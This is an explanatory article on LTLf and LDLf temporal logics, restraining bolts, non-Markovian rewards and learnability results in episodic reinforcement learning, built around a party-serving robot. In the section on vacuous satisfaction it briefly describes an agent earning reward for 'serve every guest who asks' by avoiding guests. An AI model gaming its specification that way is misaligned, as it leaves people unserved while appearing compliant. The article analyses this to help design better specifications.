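# Finite-trace temporal logics and restraining bolts in episodic reinforcement learning

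## Episodes, rewards and rules about sequences of events

Finite-trace temporal logics are formal languages for stating rules about the order of events in a process that ends. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in this field use the logics to express goals and prohibitions that concern a whole run of behaviour, such as visiting rooms in a given order or staying out of a restricted area until permission arrives. A restraining bolt is one way to impose such a rule on a learning program. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) took the name from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. The bolt in that paper is a software component that checks behaviour against temporal formulas and sends extra reward when the formulas hold.

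### Agents, rewards and the Markov property

The agent is the part of the system that makes decisions, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. In the simplest case, it is a function that assigns an action to every state.

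What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 10 counts as 10, and the same reward three steps later counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction could go on for ever. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. The value of a policy at a state is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

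The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. De Giacomo and colleagues write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, Tr, R⟩, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function Tr gives, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ gives a number for each move from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. A learning agent starts with S and A but has no access to Tr or R, so it has to find a good policy by acting and observing the resulting states and rewards.

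The word "Markov" means that neither Tr nor R takes the past as an input. The current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state, however the agent got there. This is mainly a requirement on how the state is described. A photograph of a chessboard, for example, does not show whether the king has already moved, so it does not determine whether castling is legal. Adding that fact to the description fixes the problem. Because of this requirement, an MDP with discounted return always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state, rely on this.

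### Episodes and traces

Episodic tasks break up into separate runs, such as a game, a trip through a maze or a party, while other interactions, like the control of a power plant, have no natural end. An episode lasts until the environment reaches a terminal state. The environment then resets to an initial state and the next episode begins. Formally, a terminal state leads only to itself and yields zero reward, so nothing after the end can change the return. Designers often cap the number of steps as well, as De Giacomo and colleagues did in their experiments to avoid infinite loops.

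A trace is the record of one episode. Each entry lists which facts, from a set chosen by the rule's author, are true at that step. Checking a temporal rule requires only these facts, not raw sensor readings. The facts are called fluents because they can change from one step to the next. The trace of a short episode might be: *robot at the bar*; *robot at the bar, holding juice*; *robot at Anna's table, holding juice*; *robot at Anna's table, Anna has juice*. De Giacomo and colleagues add a special fluent, *Done*, for tasks that end. It becomes true when the world reaches its final configuration, and a formula can use it to withhold a reward until the episode is over.

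The reset also limits each rule to a single episode. In the restraining-bolt framework, every new episode starts a new trace, and the evaluation of the formulas restarts. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses the same convention, with a reset returning both the environment and the automaton that tracks the rule to their initial states. A limit of one drink per guest therefore applies per party. A guest who had a drink last night may have another tonight, and a breach in one episode does not affect the evaluation of the next. To make the limit hold for a week, a host would have to make the episode a week long or include fluents that carry the count over.

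### A robot at a party

In *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) introduce their framework with the example of a service robot at a cocktail party. The robot's state contains its pose (position and heading) and the locations of the drinks, snacks and people. It can move around, pick items up and hand them over, and it earns a reward for each completed delivery. It cannot tell guests apart, and its state holds no memory of earlier deliveries. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that, with this reward alone, the robot learns to bring one item to any person by the shortest path.

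Now the host adds a rule that each guest gets one drink and one snack, and minors get no alcohol. Checking whether the robot follows this rule requires knowing who each guest is, how old they are and what they have already received, none of which is in the robot's state.

The host cannot teach the rule by adjusting the reward on single steps. Suppose that at two different parties the robot stands at Anna's table with a glass of juice and hands it to her. At the first party Anna has had nothing yet, and at the second she finished a juice some time ago. The state, the action and the next state are identical, so R has to assign the same number to both deliveries. A positive number rewards the second drink as much as the first, and a negative number punishes a delivery that the rule demands.

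The policy has the same problem. A policy that depends only on the current state picks the same action at both moments. Even if a host with a notepad gave the right reward every time, such a policy could not serve Anna the first time and pass her by the second time. The robot needs some indication of how far the serving has progressed, as well as a reward that takes earlier events into account.

The two parts of the host's rule are hard for the robot for different reasons. The ban on alcohol for minors requires perception but no memory. Someone who knows the guests' ages can judge each delivery as it happens, so a penalty on each offending delivery would express the ban. The limit of one drink each also requires memory. Even a robot that recognised every face in the room could not apply it from the present scene alone, because the scene doesn't include what Anna drank earlier (unless the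 empty glass is still in front of her). The 2020 summary introduces the party with only the alcohol ban and gives the full rule later, with the experiment, so it is easy to miss that memory and perception are separate problems.

Memory can also be missing in settings other than parties. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes an environment where the agent receives images. The current image shows where the agent is, but not which items or cells it has already visited. More generally, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) formalises three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey and proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express in some environments. The paper also gives efficient procedures that find a suitable reward function or determine that none exists. The result takes the set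 of states as given, however, and adding information to the state may make an inexpressible task expressible.

### Rewards that depend on history

One remedy is to let the reward function look at the past. A non-Markovian reward function takes as its input the whole sequence of states and actions so far:

R̄: (S × A)* → ℝ

where the star stands for finite sequences of any length. Replace R with R̄ in an MDP and the result is a non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP. If π(i) is the i-th pair of state and action in a trace π, the agent receives R̄(⟨π(1), …, π(i)⟩) at step i, and the value of the whole trace is the discounted sum

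v(π) = Σᵢ γ^(i−1) R̄(⟨π(1), …, π(i)⟩).

Policies change in the same way and now map histories to actions. The transition function stays the same, so the glasses and wheels at the party behave as before, and only the reward for the robot's conduct depends on earlier events. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a broader model in which the next observation can also depend on the entire history, which the party rule does not require.

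The idea goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. They proposed attaching values to temporal logic formulas and gave an algorithm that converts the resulting process into an equivalent ordinary MDP. Recent work, including that of Trapasso and colleagues, still builds on their definition.

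Later papers describe many rewards of this kind. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) mentions a reward for achieving a goal within k steps of a request. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) describes a robot that should always close a door after opening it and bring coffee only when someone has asked for it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

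Thiébaux and colleagues also give a small example with two states, s₀, where a fact p is false, and s₁, where it is true. From s₀, one action leads to s₁ with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5; otherwise the agent stays put. In s₁ it can stay or go back. The designer wants to reward only the first time p is true. Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If the agent is rewarded for every step in s₁, the best policy is to get there and never leave, which is worth about 9.1 from s₀. The intended reward is worth at most about 0.91, and nothing the agent does after collecting it makes any difference. The two rewards lead to different best policies once staying in s₁ is penalised.

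Adding a bit to the state that records whether p has been true before makes the reward Markovian again. There are then four states instead of two, and only one of them is rewarded. Brafman and colleagues handle the coffee example the same way, by extending the state with a record of whether a request has come in.

R̄ cannot be written out as a table because, as Brafman and colleagues note, the number of possible histories is infinite. Capping the length of the episode barely helps. A small room with 50 states and 6 actions has 300 state-action pairs, which make roughly 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ sequences of twenty steps, though many of them could never occur. An agent that treated each history as a separate situation would also rarely meet the same one twice, so it would have little to learn from.

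Adding memory to the state is far more efficient, because nearly all of the history is irrelevant to any given rule. With two guests, the drink-and-snack part of the party rule depends on four yes-or-no facts, which have 16 combinations, and the designer needs one more condition to record that the rule has been broken. But Bacchus and colleagues warned that it is often difficult to "hand craft" states with the right amount of history in them. With twenty guests, for example, there are forty such facts and about a trillion combinations. For every new rule, the designer has to work out which facts are enough and how each one changes from step to step. The pill rule needs a clock as well as a count. Unnecessary facts also do harm, because many methods for solving MDPs slow down as the number of states grows.

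A formula in a temporal logic can state the rule compactly and leave the bookkeeping to an algorithm. The remaining problem is teaching the formula to an agent that learns only from reward and whose sensors may not detect the facts the formula mentions. The host means "one drink each" as a limit on what the robot may do, but the robot receives it as a number added to its other rewards, and a large enough reward for something else could outweigh it.

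## Temporal logic on finite traces: LTLf and LDLf

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary true-or-false logic with operators such as "next", "until" and "always". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a specification language for concurrent programs, and its formulas describe infinite traces. Researchers in automated planning and business-process modelling later applied these formulas to processes that end, often without checking whether they still meant the same thing. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examined the finite-trace version, called LTLf, and proposed a more expressive logic, LDLf. A restraining bolt can use rules written in either logic.

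### Syntax and truth conditions

The smallest LTLf formulas are single fluents. Larger ones follow the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Xφ | φ₁ U φ₂

where p stands for any fluent, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X means "next" and U means "until". "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations, as in ordinary logic.

A formula is true or false at a position of a trace. Number the positions of a trace π from 0 to *last*, let π(i) be the set of fluents true at position i, and write π, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true at position i of π". The truth conditions are:

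- π, i ⊨ p if p is in π(i).
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true at i.
- π, i ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ if both φ₁ and φ₂ are true at i.
- π, i ⊨ Xφ if i < *last* and π, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- π, i ⊨ φ₁ U φ₂ if there is a position j, with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, where φ₂ is true, and φ₁ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. (The informal description of "until" in the 2013 paper has the two arguments the wrong way round. Its formal condition is the one above.)

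A few abbreviations cover most practical rules:

- Fφ, "eventually φ", is true U φ.
- Gφ, "always φ", is ¬F¬φ.
- Weak next is ¬X¬φ. It means that φ is true at the next step if there is one.
- Last is ¬X true. It is true only at the final step.
- φ₁ W φ₂, "weak until", is (φ₁ U φ₂) ∨ Gφ₁. It allows φ₁ to stay true to the end without φ₂ ever happening.

Both F and G include the present step.

In the four-step trace from the party, the robot picks up juice at the bar (position 1), carries it to Anna's table (position 2) and gives it to her (position 3). At position 0, "X holding" is true, and so is "at bar U holding", because the robot stays at the bar until it picks up the glass. "Holding U Anna has juice" is false at position 0, where the robot's hands are empty, and true at position 1. "F Anna has juice" is true at all four positions.

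### The party rule as a set of formulas

For Anna alone, let *drink* be true at each step where the robot hands her a drink, *alcohol* be true when that drink is alcoholic, and *minor* be true if she is underage.

| What the host means | LTLf formula |
|---|---|
| Anna gets a drink | F drink |
| Anna gets no second drink | ¬F(drink ∧ XF drink) |
| Anna gets no alcohol if she is a minor | G(alcohol → ¬minor) |

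The X in the second formula is necessary. F includes the present step, so without the X, "drink ∧ F drink" would be true at the first delivery and the formula would forbid Anna any drink at all. The fluent must also represent the delivery. If the designer used "Anna has juice" instead, Anna would break the rule by holding her glass for two steps.

A host who only wants to set a limit can leave out the first formula. The complete rule adds two formulas for the snack, which makes five per guest, or a hundred for a party of twenty. Each guest needs separate formulas because LTLf has no quantifier to express "for every guest". First-order logics can quantify over objects, and *Do It for HER* (2026) uses a first-order temporal logic to specify rewards for reinforcement learning.

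Rules about permission usually call for the weak until. In his lecture slides, Patrizi, in *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, writes the rule that a robot needs permission before it enters a restricted area as

(¬inArea U permission) ∨ G¬inArea

which is ¬inArea W permission. The second half covers a robot that never goes near the area. With the first half alone, the robot would have to obtain permission at some point even if it had no use for it.

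### What changes when the trace ends

On an infinite trace there is always a next step, so exactly one of Xp and X¬p is true at every step. At the last step of a finite trace both are false, because both require a next step. ¬Xp is therefore not equivalent to X¬p on finite traces, and a designer has to choose between the strong and the weak next.

The formula G(open → X close) requires the robot to close a door immediately after opening it. If the robot opens the door at the last step of the episode, X close is false and the robot has broken the rule. With the weak next, G(open → ¬X¬close), the same trace satisfies the rule. The strong version is suitable when the door must not be left open at the end of the episode. The weak version is more reasonable if the episode could end at any moment, before the robot has a chance to close the door.

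Some formulas change more drastically. On an infinite trace, GFp ("always eventually p") means that p is true infinitely often, and FGp ("eventually always p") means that p stays true forever from some point on. A light that blinks forever satisfies the first but not the second. On a finite trace, both mean that p is true at the last step. GFp requires Fp to be true at the last step, which is possible only if p is true there. Conversely, if p is true at the last step, Fp is true at every step. FGp requires p to be true from some step through the end, which includes the last step. Conversely, if p is true at the last step, Gp is true there, so FGp is true.

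Finite-trace semantics can turn a sensible rule into a trivial one. "Always eventually at the charger" requires a robot that runs forever to keep going back to recharge. In an episode of 200 steps, the same formula only requires the robot to be at the charger at step 200, so it can ignore the charger until then.

A formula can also become impossible to satisfy. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, a paper from 2014, give this example:

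Fa ∧ G(a → Fb) ∧ G(b → Fa) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

If a means "in room A" and b means "in room B", the formula requires the robot to visit A at some point, to follow every visit to A with a later visit to B and every visit to B with a later visit to A, and never to be in both rooms at once. On an infinite trace, the robot can satisfy the formula by alternating between the rooms forever. No finite trace satisfies it, because the final visit would have to be followed by a visit to the other room. A designer who copied this patrol rule from the infinite setting would therefore be specifying a task that the robot cannot complete in any episode.

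### Which formulas keep their meaning

The 2014 paper also gives an exact test for when a formula can safely be moved between finite and infinite traces. A finite trace can be extended forever with steps in which a new fluent, *end*, is true and every other fluent is false. A formula is "insensitive to infiniteness" if its truth value on each finite trace is the same as on that trace's infinite extension. Earlier researchers had assumed that this kind of padding works for every formula.

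To test whether a formula φ is insensitive, we first rewrite it so that its operators stop at the end marker. For example, Xφ becomes X(φ ∧ ¬end) and φ₁ U φ₂ becomes φ₁ U (φ₂ ∧ ¬end), with the same rewriting applied to the parts. Then φ is insensitive exactly when it agrees with its rewritten version on every infinite trace of the padded form. Existing software can check this because it is a question about ordinary LTL. De Giacomo and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to test the eighteen standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes through constraints. Seventeen passed the test. The patterns include "every a has a later b" and "b only after a".

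The exception was "negation chain succession", the rule that b may not come immediately after a. As a formula it is G(a → X¬b). On a finite trace this also forbids a at the last step, because X¬b is false there, and none of the informal descriptions of the pattern mentioned such a ban. The weak next fixes it: G(a → ¬Xb). (The 2014 paper prints an equivalence sign where the formula needs the arrow, which Patrizi's slides have.)

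Negating an insensitive formula or joining two of them with "and" gives another insensitive formula. The party rule is insensitive for this reason, and so are prohibitions like G¬inArea, since the padding makes inArea false. "Always a" is not insensitive. A finite trace satisfies it if a is true up to the end, but no padded trace does, because the padding makes a false. A designer who reuses tools built for infinite traces therefore needs to take more care with a rule like "keep the lights on" than with one like "stay out of the kitchen".

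### Verdicts during and after an episode

Every LTLf formula is either true or false of a completed episode. Under infinite-trace LTL, a finite number of steps can leave some formulas undecided. After a thousand steps without falling into a hole, "always avoid holes" could still fail, and after a thousand steps without reaching the goal, "eventually reach the goal" could still succeed. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) and Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, both choose LTLf for learning agents because episodes end.

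While an episode is still running, two truth values are not enough to describe the status of a formula. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four, taken from research on monitoring running software. A formula may be permanently satisfied, temporarily satisfied, temporarily violated or permanently violated, depending on whether the trace so far satisfies it and whether any continuation could change that. Suppose the rule is that Anna gets exactly one drink. Before the robot delivers the first drink, the rule is temporarily violated, and it would be false if the party stopped there. The first drink makes it temporarily satisfied, and a second makes it permanently violated.

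The final verdict does not reveal how the agent earned it. Bacchiani illustrates this in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses ice to a goal. The specification is

F goal ∧ G¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two paths of eight moves satisfy the formula. One passes through a cell marked *act* and later through one marked *reset*. The other never touches *act*, so the last clause is true only because its condition never arises. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Bacchiani detects it by checking whether the path would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. The path that avoids *act* would, so it satisfies the clause vacuously. At the party, a robot under the rule "serve every guest who asks" could comply by staying where no guest can ask, and it would receive the reward without serving anyone.

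### Why infinite-trace objectives are hard to learn

An agent that knows its environment's transition probabilities can compute an optimal policy for an LTL formula on infinite traces. A learning agent has only samples, and *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this is a severe limitation. The paper uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard, which requires the algorithm to output, after N sampled transitions and with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

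They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first k steps of a trace, for some fixed k, always determine whether the formula holds. For example, "a ∧ Xa" is finitary because it depends only on the first two steps. Neither "F goal" nor "G¬hole" is finitary.

The argument uses two environments, both starting in a state g with two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal h with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p; otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second, the actions swap roles. Repeating the right action eventually reaches h with probability 1, while the wrong action never reaches it. Until the agent has left g at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in.

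With N samples, the probability of seeing no such move is at least (1 − p)^N, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. So ½(1 − p)^N can be at most δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 samples when p = 0.01 and about 16,100 when p = 0.0001. The agent does not know p, and the bound grows without limit as p shrinks, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. For each formula, they find a loop that a trace can repeat any number of times and still go on to either satisfy or violate the formula, and they build the same pair of environments around it. When they ran existing algorithms on the example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed to learn reliably rose steeply as p fell.

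At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules or for reaching a goal. In their safety example, an agent can stay in one of two places, one perfectly safe and the other with a tiny risk of disaster at every step. Over infinite time this risk becomes a certainty, so staying in the safe place succeeds with probability 1 and staying in the risky one with probability 0, but a finite sample may show no difference between them.

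They also proved that translating such rules into discounted reward can fail. For any reward function and discount factor chosen to express "eventually reach the goal", there are transition probabilities for which the reward favours a policy that is less likely to reach the goal. This holds even if the reward depends on history. It happens because discounting reduces the value of reaching the goal later. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. A shortcut reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, while a slow route has a 1% chance of arriving at each step and is certain to arrive eventually. The expected discounted reward is about 0.89 for the shortcut and 0.50 for the slow route.

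Finite traces alone do not remove the difficulty. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that LTLf traces are finite but can have any length, so the example still works if an episode continues until the agent leaves g. A maximum length of H steps removes the difficulty, because every formula is then decided by step H. It also limits the loss from a wrong guess. With p = 0.0001 and episodes of 100 steps, the right action reaches the goal only about 1% of the time, so guessing wrong lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point. In general, events too rare to sample have little effect within the episode. Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their theorem by reducing a finitary formula to a reward problem with a fixed horizon. They leave open whether the restraining bolt's objectives, which they class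 with other variants of LTL, are learnable.

Other approaches avoid the limit set by the 2021 theorem by assuming more information about the environment or accepting a weaker guarantee. For example, an algorithm can have a PAC guarantee if it knows the environment's smallest transition probability or which transitions are possible. By the theorem, any guarantee for full LTL must depend on something about the environment beyond its numbers of states and actions. Researchers are still looking for conditions that make the problem tractable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies a learnable class of objectives, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm for LTL, and *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) treats goal-reaching in a restricted class of environments.

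### When a time limit ends the episode

Capping episode length helps the learner, but it can make a formula's truth value misleading. Suppose training episodes stop after 200 steps and a guest asks for a drink at step 199. G(request → F served) is then false, although the robot did nothing wrong. Conversely, "never enter the kitchen" is true for a robot that was one step from the kitchen door when the episode ended.

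*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes termination, when the environment reaches a terminal state, from truncation, when a time limit stops an agent that could have continued. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task.

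If it does, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, the agent can wait in a safe state for zero reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 at once and then -1 at every further step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent without a clock cannot learn this, because step 5 and step 199 look the same to it. The agent also needs to know the time left when the truth of an LTLf rule depends on the last step. For example, a robot with the rule "Be at the charger when the episode ends" needs to know when to head back.

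If the time limit is only a training device, the agent should learn as though the episode had continued. Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, so at a cut-off they can bootstrap, which means adding the final state's estimated value in place of the rewards that would have followed. Pardo and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When they treated the limit as part of the task and told the robot how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the end. With bootstrapping, a robot trained only on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

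For temporal rules, the four monitoring verdicts show which results a cut-off could have distorted. A permanent verdict is safe because no continuation would have changed it, but a temporary one depends on when the episode was cut off. If the limit is only for training, it is reasonable to assign rewards for permanent verdicts and bootstrap on temporary ones, provided the agent's state records how far the formula has progressed. A simpler safeguard is the fluent *Done*, which stays false when time runs out. An agent rewarded for F(Done ∧ φ) therefore gets nothing for a truncated episode, however well it was doing.

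### LDLf: regular expressions inside formulas

LTLf has a gap in what it can express. Suppose a robot has to send a status signal at every second step and may do as it likes in between. Strict alternation is easy to write in LTLf, since each signal has to be followed by silence and each silence by a signal. When the steps in between are free, a formula has to keep track of whether the current position is even or odd, and LTLf has no means of doing so. De Giacomo and Vardi designed LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, to fill this gap. It takes its syntax from a logic for reasoning about programs and puts regular expressions, the patterns familiar from text search, inside temporal formulas:

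φ ::= tt | ff | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ⟨ρ⟩φ | [ρ]φ

ρ ::= ψ | φ? | ρ₁ + ρ₂ | ρ₁;ρ₂ | ρ∗

The formula tt is always true and ff is always false. The symbol ρ stands for a path expression, a pattern for a stretch of the trace. The simplest pattern is a formula ψ without temporal operators, which matches one step where ψ is true and moves on to the next position. A test, φ?, checks that φ is true at the current position without moving on. The plus sign means a choice between two patterns, the semicolon means one pattern followed by another, and the star means any number of repetitions, including none.

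The diamond formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a position if at least one stretch of the trace starting there matches ρ and ends where φ is true. The box formula [ρ]φ is true if every stretch starting there that matches ρ ends where φ is true, so it is also true when no stretch matches.

In the semantics that De Giacomo and colleagues use in their 2020 monitoring paper, a path can move one point past the end of the trace. For example, a trace with positions 0 to 3 has a further point, 4, where nothing remains to be read. The formula [true]ff, abbreviated as end, is true only at this point, because the pattern "true" matches any step that exists. ⟨p⟩tt is false there for every p, because it needs an actual step where p is true.

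The rule "p at every second step", counting from the first, can now be written as

[(true;true)∗] (end ∨ ⟨p⟩tt).

The pattern (true;true)∗ matches stretches of even length, including 0, so it leads from position 0 to positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. The formula requires that at each of these, either p is true or the trace is over. On a trace of five steps, at positions 0 to 4, it requires p at 0, 2 and 4. On a trace of four steps, the pattern leads to 0, 2 and the point past the end. Without the guard "end ∨", the formula would require p at that point too, so it would be false on every trace of even length, even one where p was true at every step. The guard is unnecessary in the original 2013 semantics, where positions stop at the last step, so mixing the two conventions can easily produce a wrong formula.

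Every LTLf formula has an LDLf equivalent. With guards for the later semantics, the translations are:

| LTLf | LDLf |
|---|---|
| p | ⟨p⟩tt |
| Xφ | ⟨true⟩ (φ ∧ ¬end) |
| Fφ | ⟨true∗⟩ (φ ∧ ¬end) |
| Gφ | [true∗] (end ∨ φ) |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | ⟨(φ₁?;true)∗⟩ (φ₂ ∧ ¬end) |

The last line needs a test because the left side of an "until" may itself be a temporal formula, while a single step of a path expression can match only non-temporal formulas. The path expression therefore tests φ₁, moves one step and repeats. The translation in the 2013 paper leaves out the test, so it covers only the case where φ₁ is non-temporal. Patrizi's slides include the test.

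Regular expressions also suit rules that describe a procedure. Patrizi gives the example of a robot that needs a new permission for each visit to a restricted area:

⟨((¬inArea)∗; getPerm; (¬inArea)∗; inArea; inArea∗)∗; (¬inArea)∗⟩end

This describes a loop in which the robot spends some time outside, gets permission, perhaps waits a little longer, and then stays inside for one or more steps. It can repeat the loop any number of times before a final period outside, and the pattern must match the whole trace.

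### Expressive power and cost

LTLf and first-order logic can express exactly the same properties of finite sequences. First-order formulas refer to individual positions and their order. For example, "every low-power warning is followed by a recharge", written G(low → F recharged) in LTLf, becomes "for every position x where *low* is true, there is a position y, at x or later, where *recharged* is true".

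Star-free regular expressions have the same expressive power as LTLf. They use choice, sequence and complement ("everything that does not match") but no star. Some patterns usually written with a star can be rewritten using complement. For example, p∗ matches exactly the traces that contain no step where p is false. The pattern (true;true)∗, which matches traces of even length, has no star-free equivalent.

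LDLf is as expressive as monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of positions. It can therefore express the signalling rule by stating that some set contains the first position and every second position after it, and that p is true throughout that set. Regular expressions and finite automata have the same expressive power, so a formula can be translated into an automaton, a simple machine that an agent can use in learning.

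De Giacomo and Vardi proved that LDLf's extra expressive power does not raise the worst-case complexity of reasoning. For both logics, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any trace satisfies a formula, whether every trace does, or whether one formula implies another. These problems can be solved using memory polynomial in the formula's length, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. Adding "and" and "not" to regular expressions would make reasoning much harder. Even without the star operator, deciding whether any trace matches such an expression takes time that no fixed tower of exponentials can bound.

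A designer can use these checks before training. A satisfiability check would show that no episode can satisfy the patrol rule, and an implication check can show that a new house rule adds nothing to the old ones. Evaluating a formula on one recorded episode takes far less computation than either check.

Both logics also have pure-past versions, whose operators refer to earlier steps instead of later ones. "Yesterday" (Y) and "since" replace "next" and "until", and they can be used to define "once" (O), meaning now or at some earlier step. The pure-past version of LTLf can describe the same sets of finite traces as LTLf, but some rules are more natural to write in it. For example, the formula "drink ∧ YO drink" is true exactly when the robot hands Anna a drink after having already given her one. A designer could attach a penalty to this formula, and the robot would receive the penalty on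 the second delivery.

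## From a formula to a reward the agent can learn from

A reinforcement learning algorithm takes in states and rewards, so it cannot use a formula directly. Software has to track the formula as the episode unfolds, give reward when the formula is true, and provide the memory the agent needs to earn that reward. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) makes this possible. It has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states. As it reads a trace, its current state and the facts true at each step determine its next state. The DFA accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last step.

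A DFA is a tuple ⟨2^P, Q, q₀, δ, F⟩. P is the set of fluents, 2^P is the set of all combinations of fluents that could be true at one step, Q is the set of states, q₀ is the initial state, δ: Q × 2^P → Q is the transition function, and F is the set of accepting states. For every LTLf or LDLf formula, there is a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

### Translating the formula

Consider a corridor of three cells. A drink stands in the left cell, the robot starts in the middle, and a guest waits in the right cell. The robot can move left or right, and it picks up the drink by entering the left cell. The rule "collect the drink, then reach the guest" is

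F(drink ∧ F guest)

where *drink* is true when the robot is in the left cell and *guest* is true when it is in the right cell.

An algorithm translates a formula by working out, after each step, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. At the start, this is the whole formula, and a step in the middle cell doesn't change it. When the robot enters the left cell, either this visit can count as the required one, which leaves only "F guest", or a later visit can, which leaves the whole formula. An automaton with choices like this is a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA). It accepts a trace if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state.

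De Giacomo and Vardi's *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* gives an algorithm that builds an NFA for any LDLf formula. Each state is a set of subformulas, all of which the rest of the trace must satisfy. The empty set means nothing remains to be satisfied.

An agent needs a single record of its progress, but the NFA could be in any of several states. The standard subset construction solves this by tracking the set of all states the NFA could be in and treating each such set as one state of a new automaton. The new automaton is a DFA because the current set and the new facts determine the next set. For example, after the robot picks up the drink, the set contains both "F guest" and the whole formula.

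Finally, the algorithm merges states that accept the same continuations. Any continuation that satisfies the whole formula also satisfies "F guest", so the whole formula adds nothing to the list in the example. The result is the smallest possible DFA for the formula, and it is unique. For the corridor, it has three states:

| State | Meaning | Next state if *drink* | Next state if *guest* | Next state if neither |
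|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (initial) | no drink yet | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ | has the drink | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ (accepting) | rule satisfied | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

### How large the DFA can get

The translation can cause exponential growth at two steps. A formula with n subformulas has 2ⁿ sets of subformulas, so the NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula. An NFA with k states has 2ᵏ sets of states, so the DFA can be exponentially larger than the NFA. In the worst case, the number of DFA states is therefore doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

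No translation can avoid this blowup for every formula. Suppose guests call out codes of n binary digits during a party, and the last guest must give a code that matches one called out earlier. An LTLf formula of length roughly n² can state this rule by comparing the codes digit by digit. An NFA can guess which earlier code will match and store only that one, which takes roughly 2ⁿ states. A DFA cannot guess, so it has to keep track of the set of all codes called out so far, with a different state for each possible set. With five digits there are 32 possible codes, so the DFA needs at least 2³² states, or about 4.3 billion.

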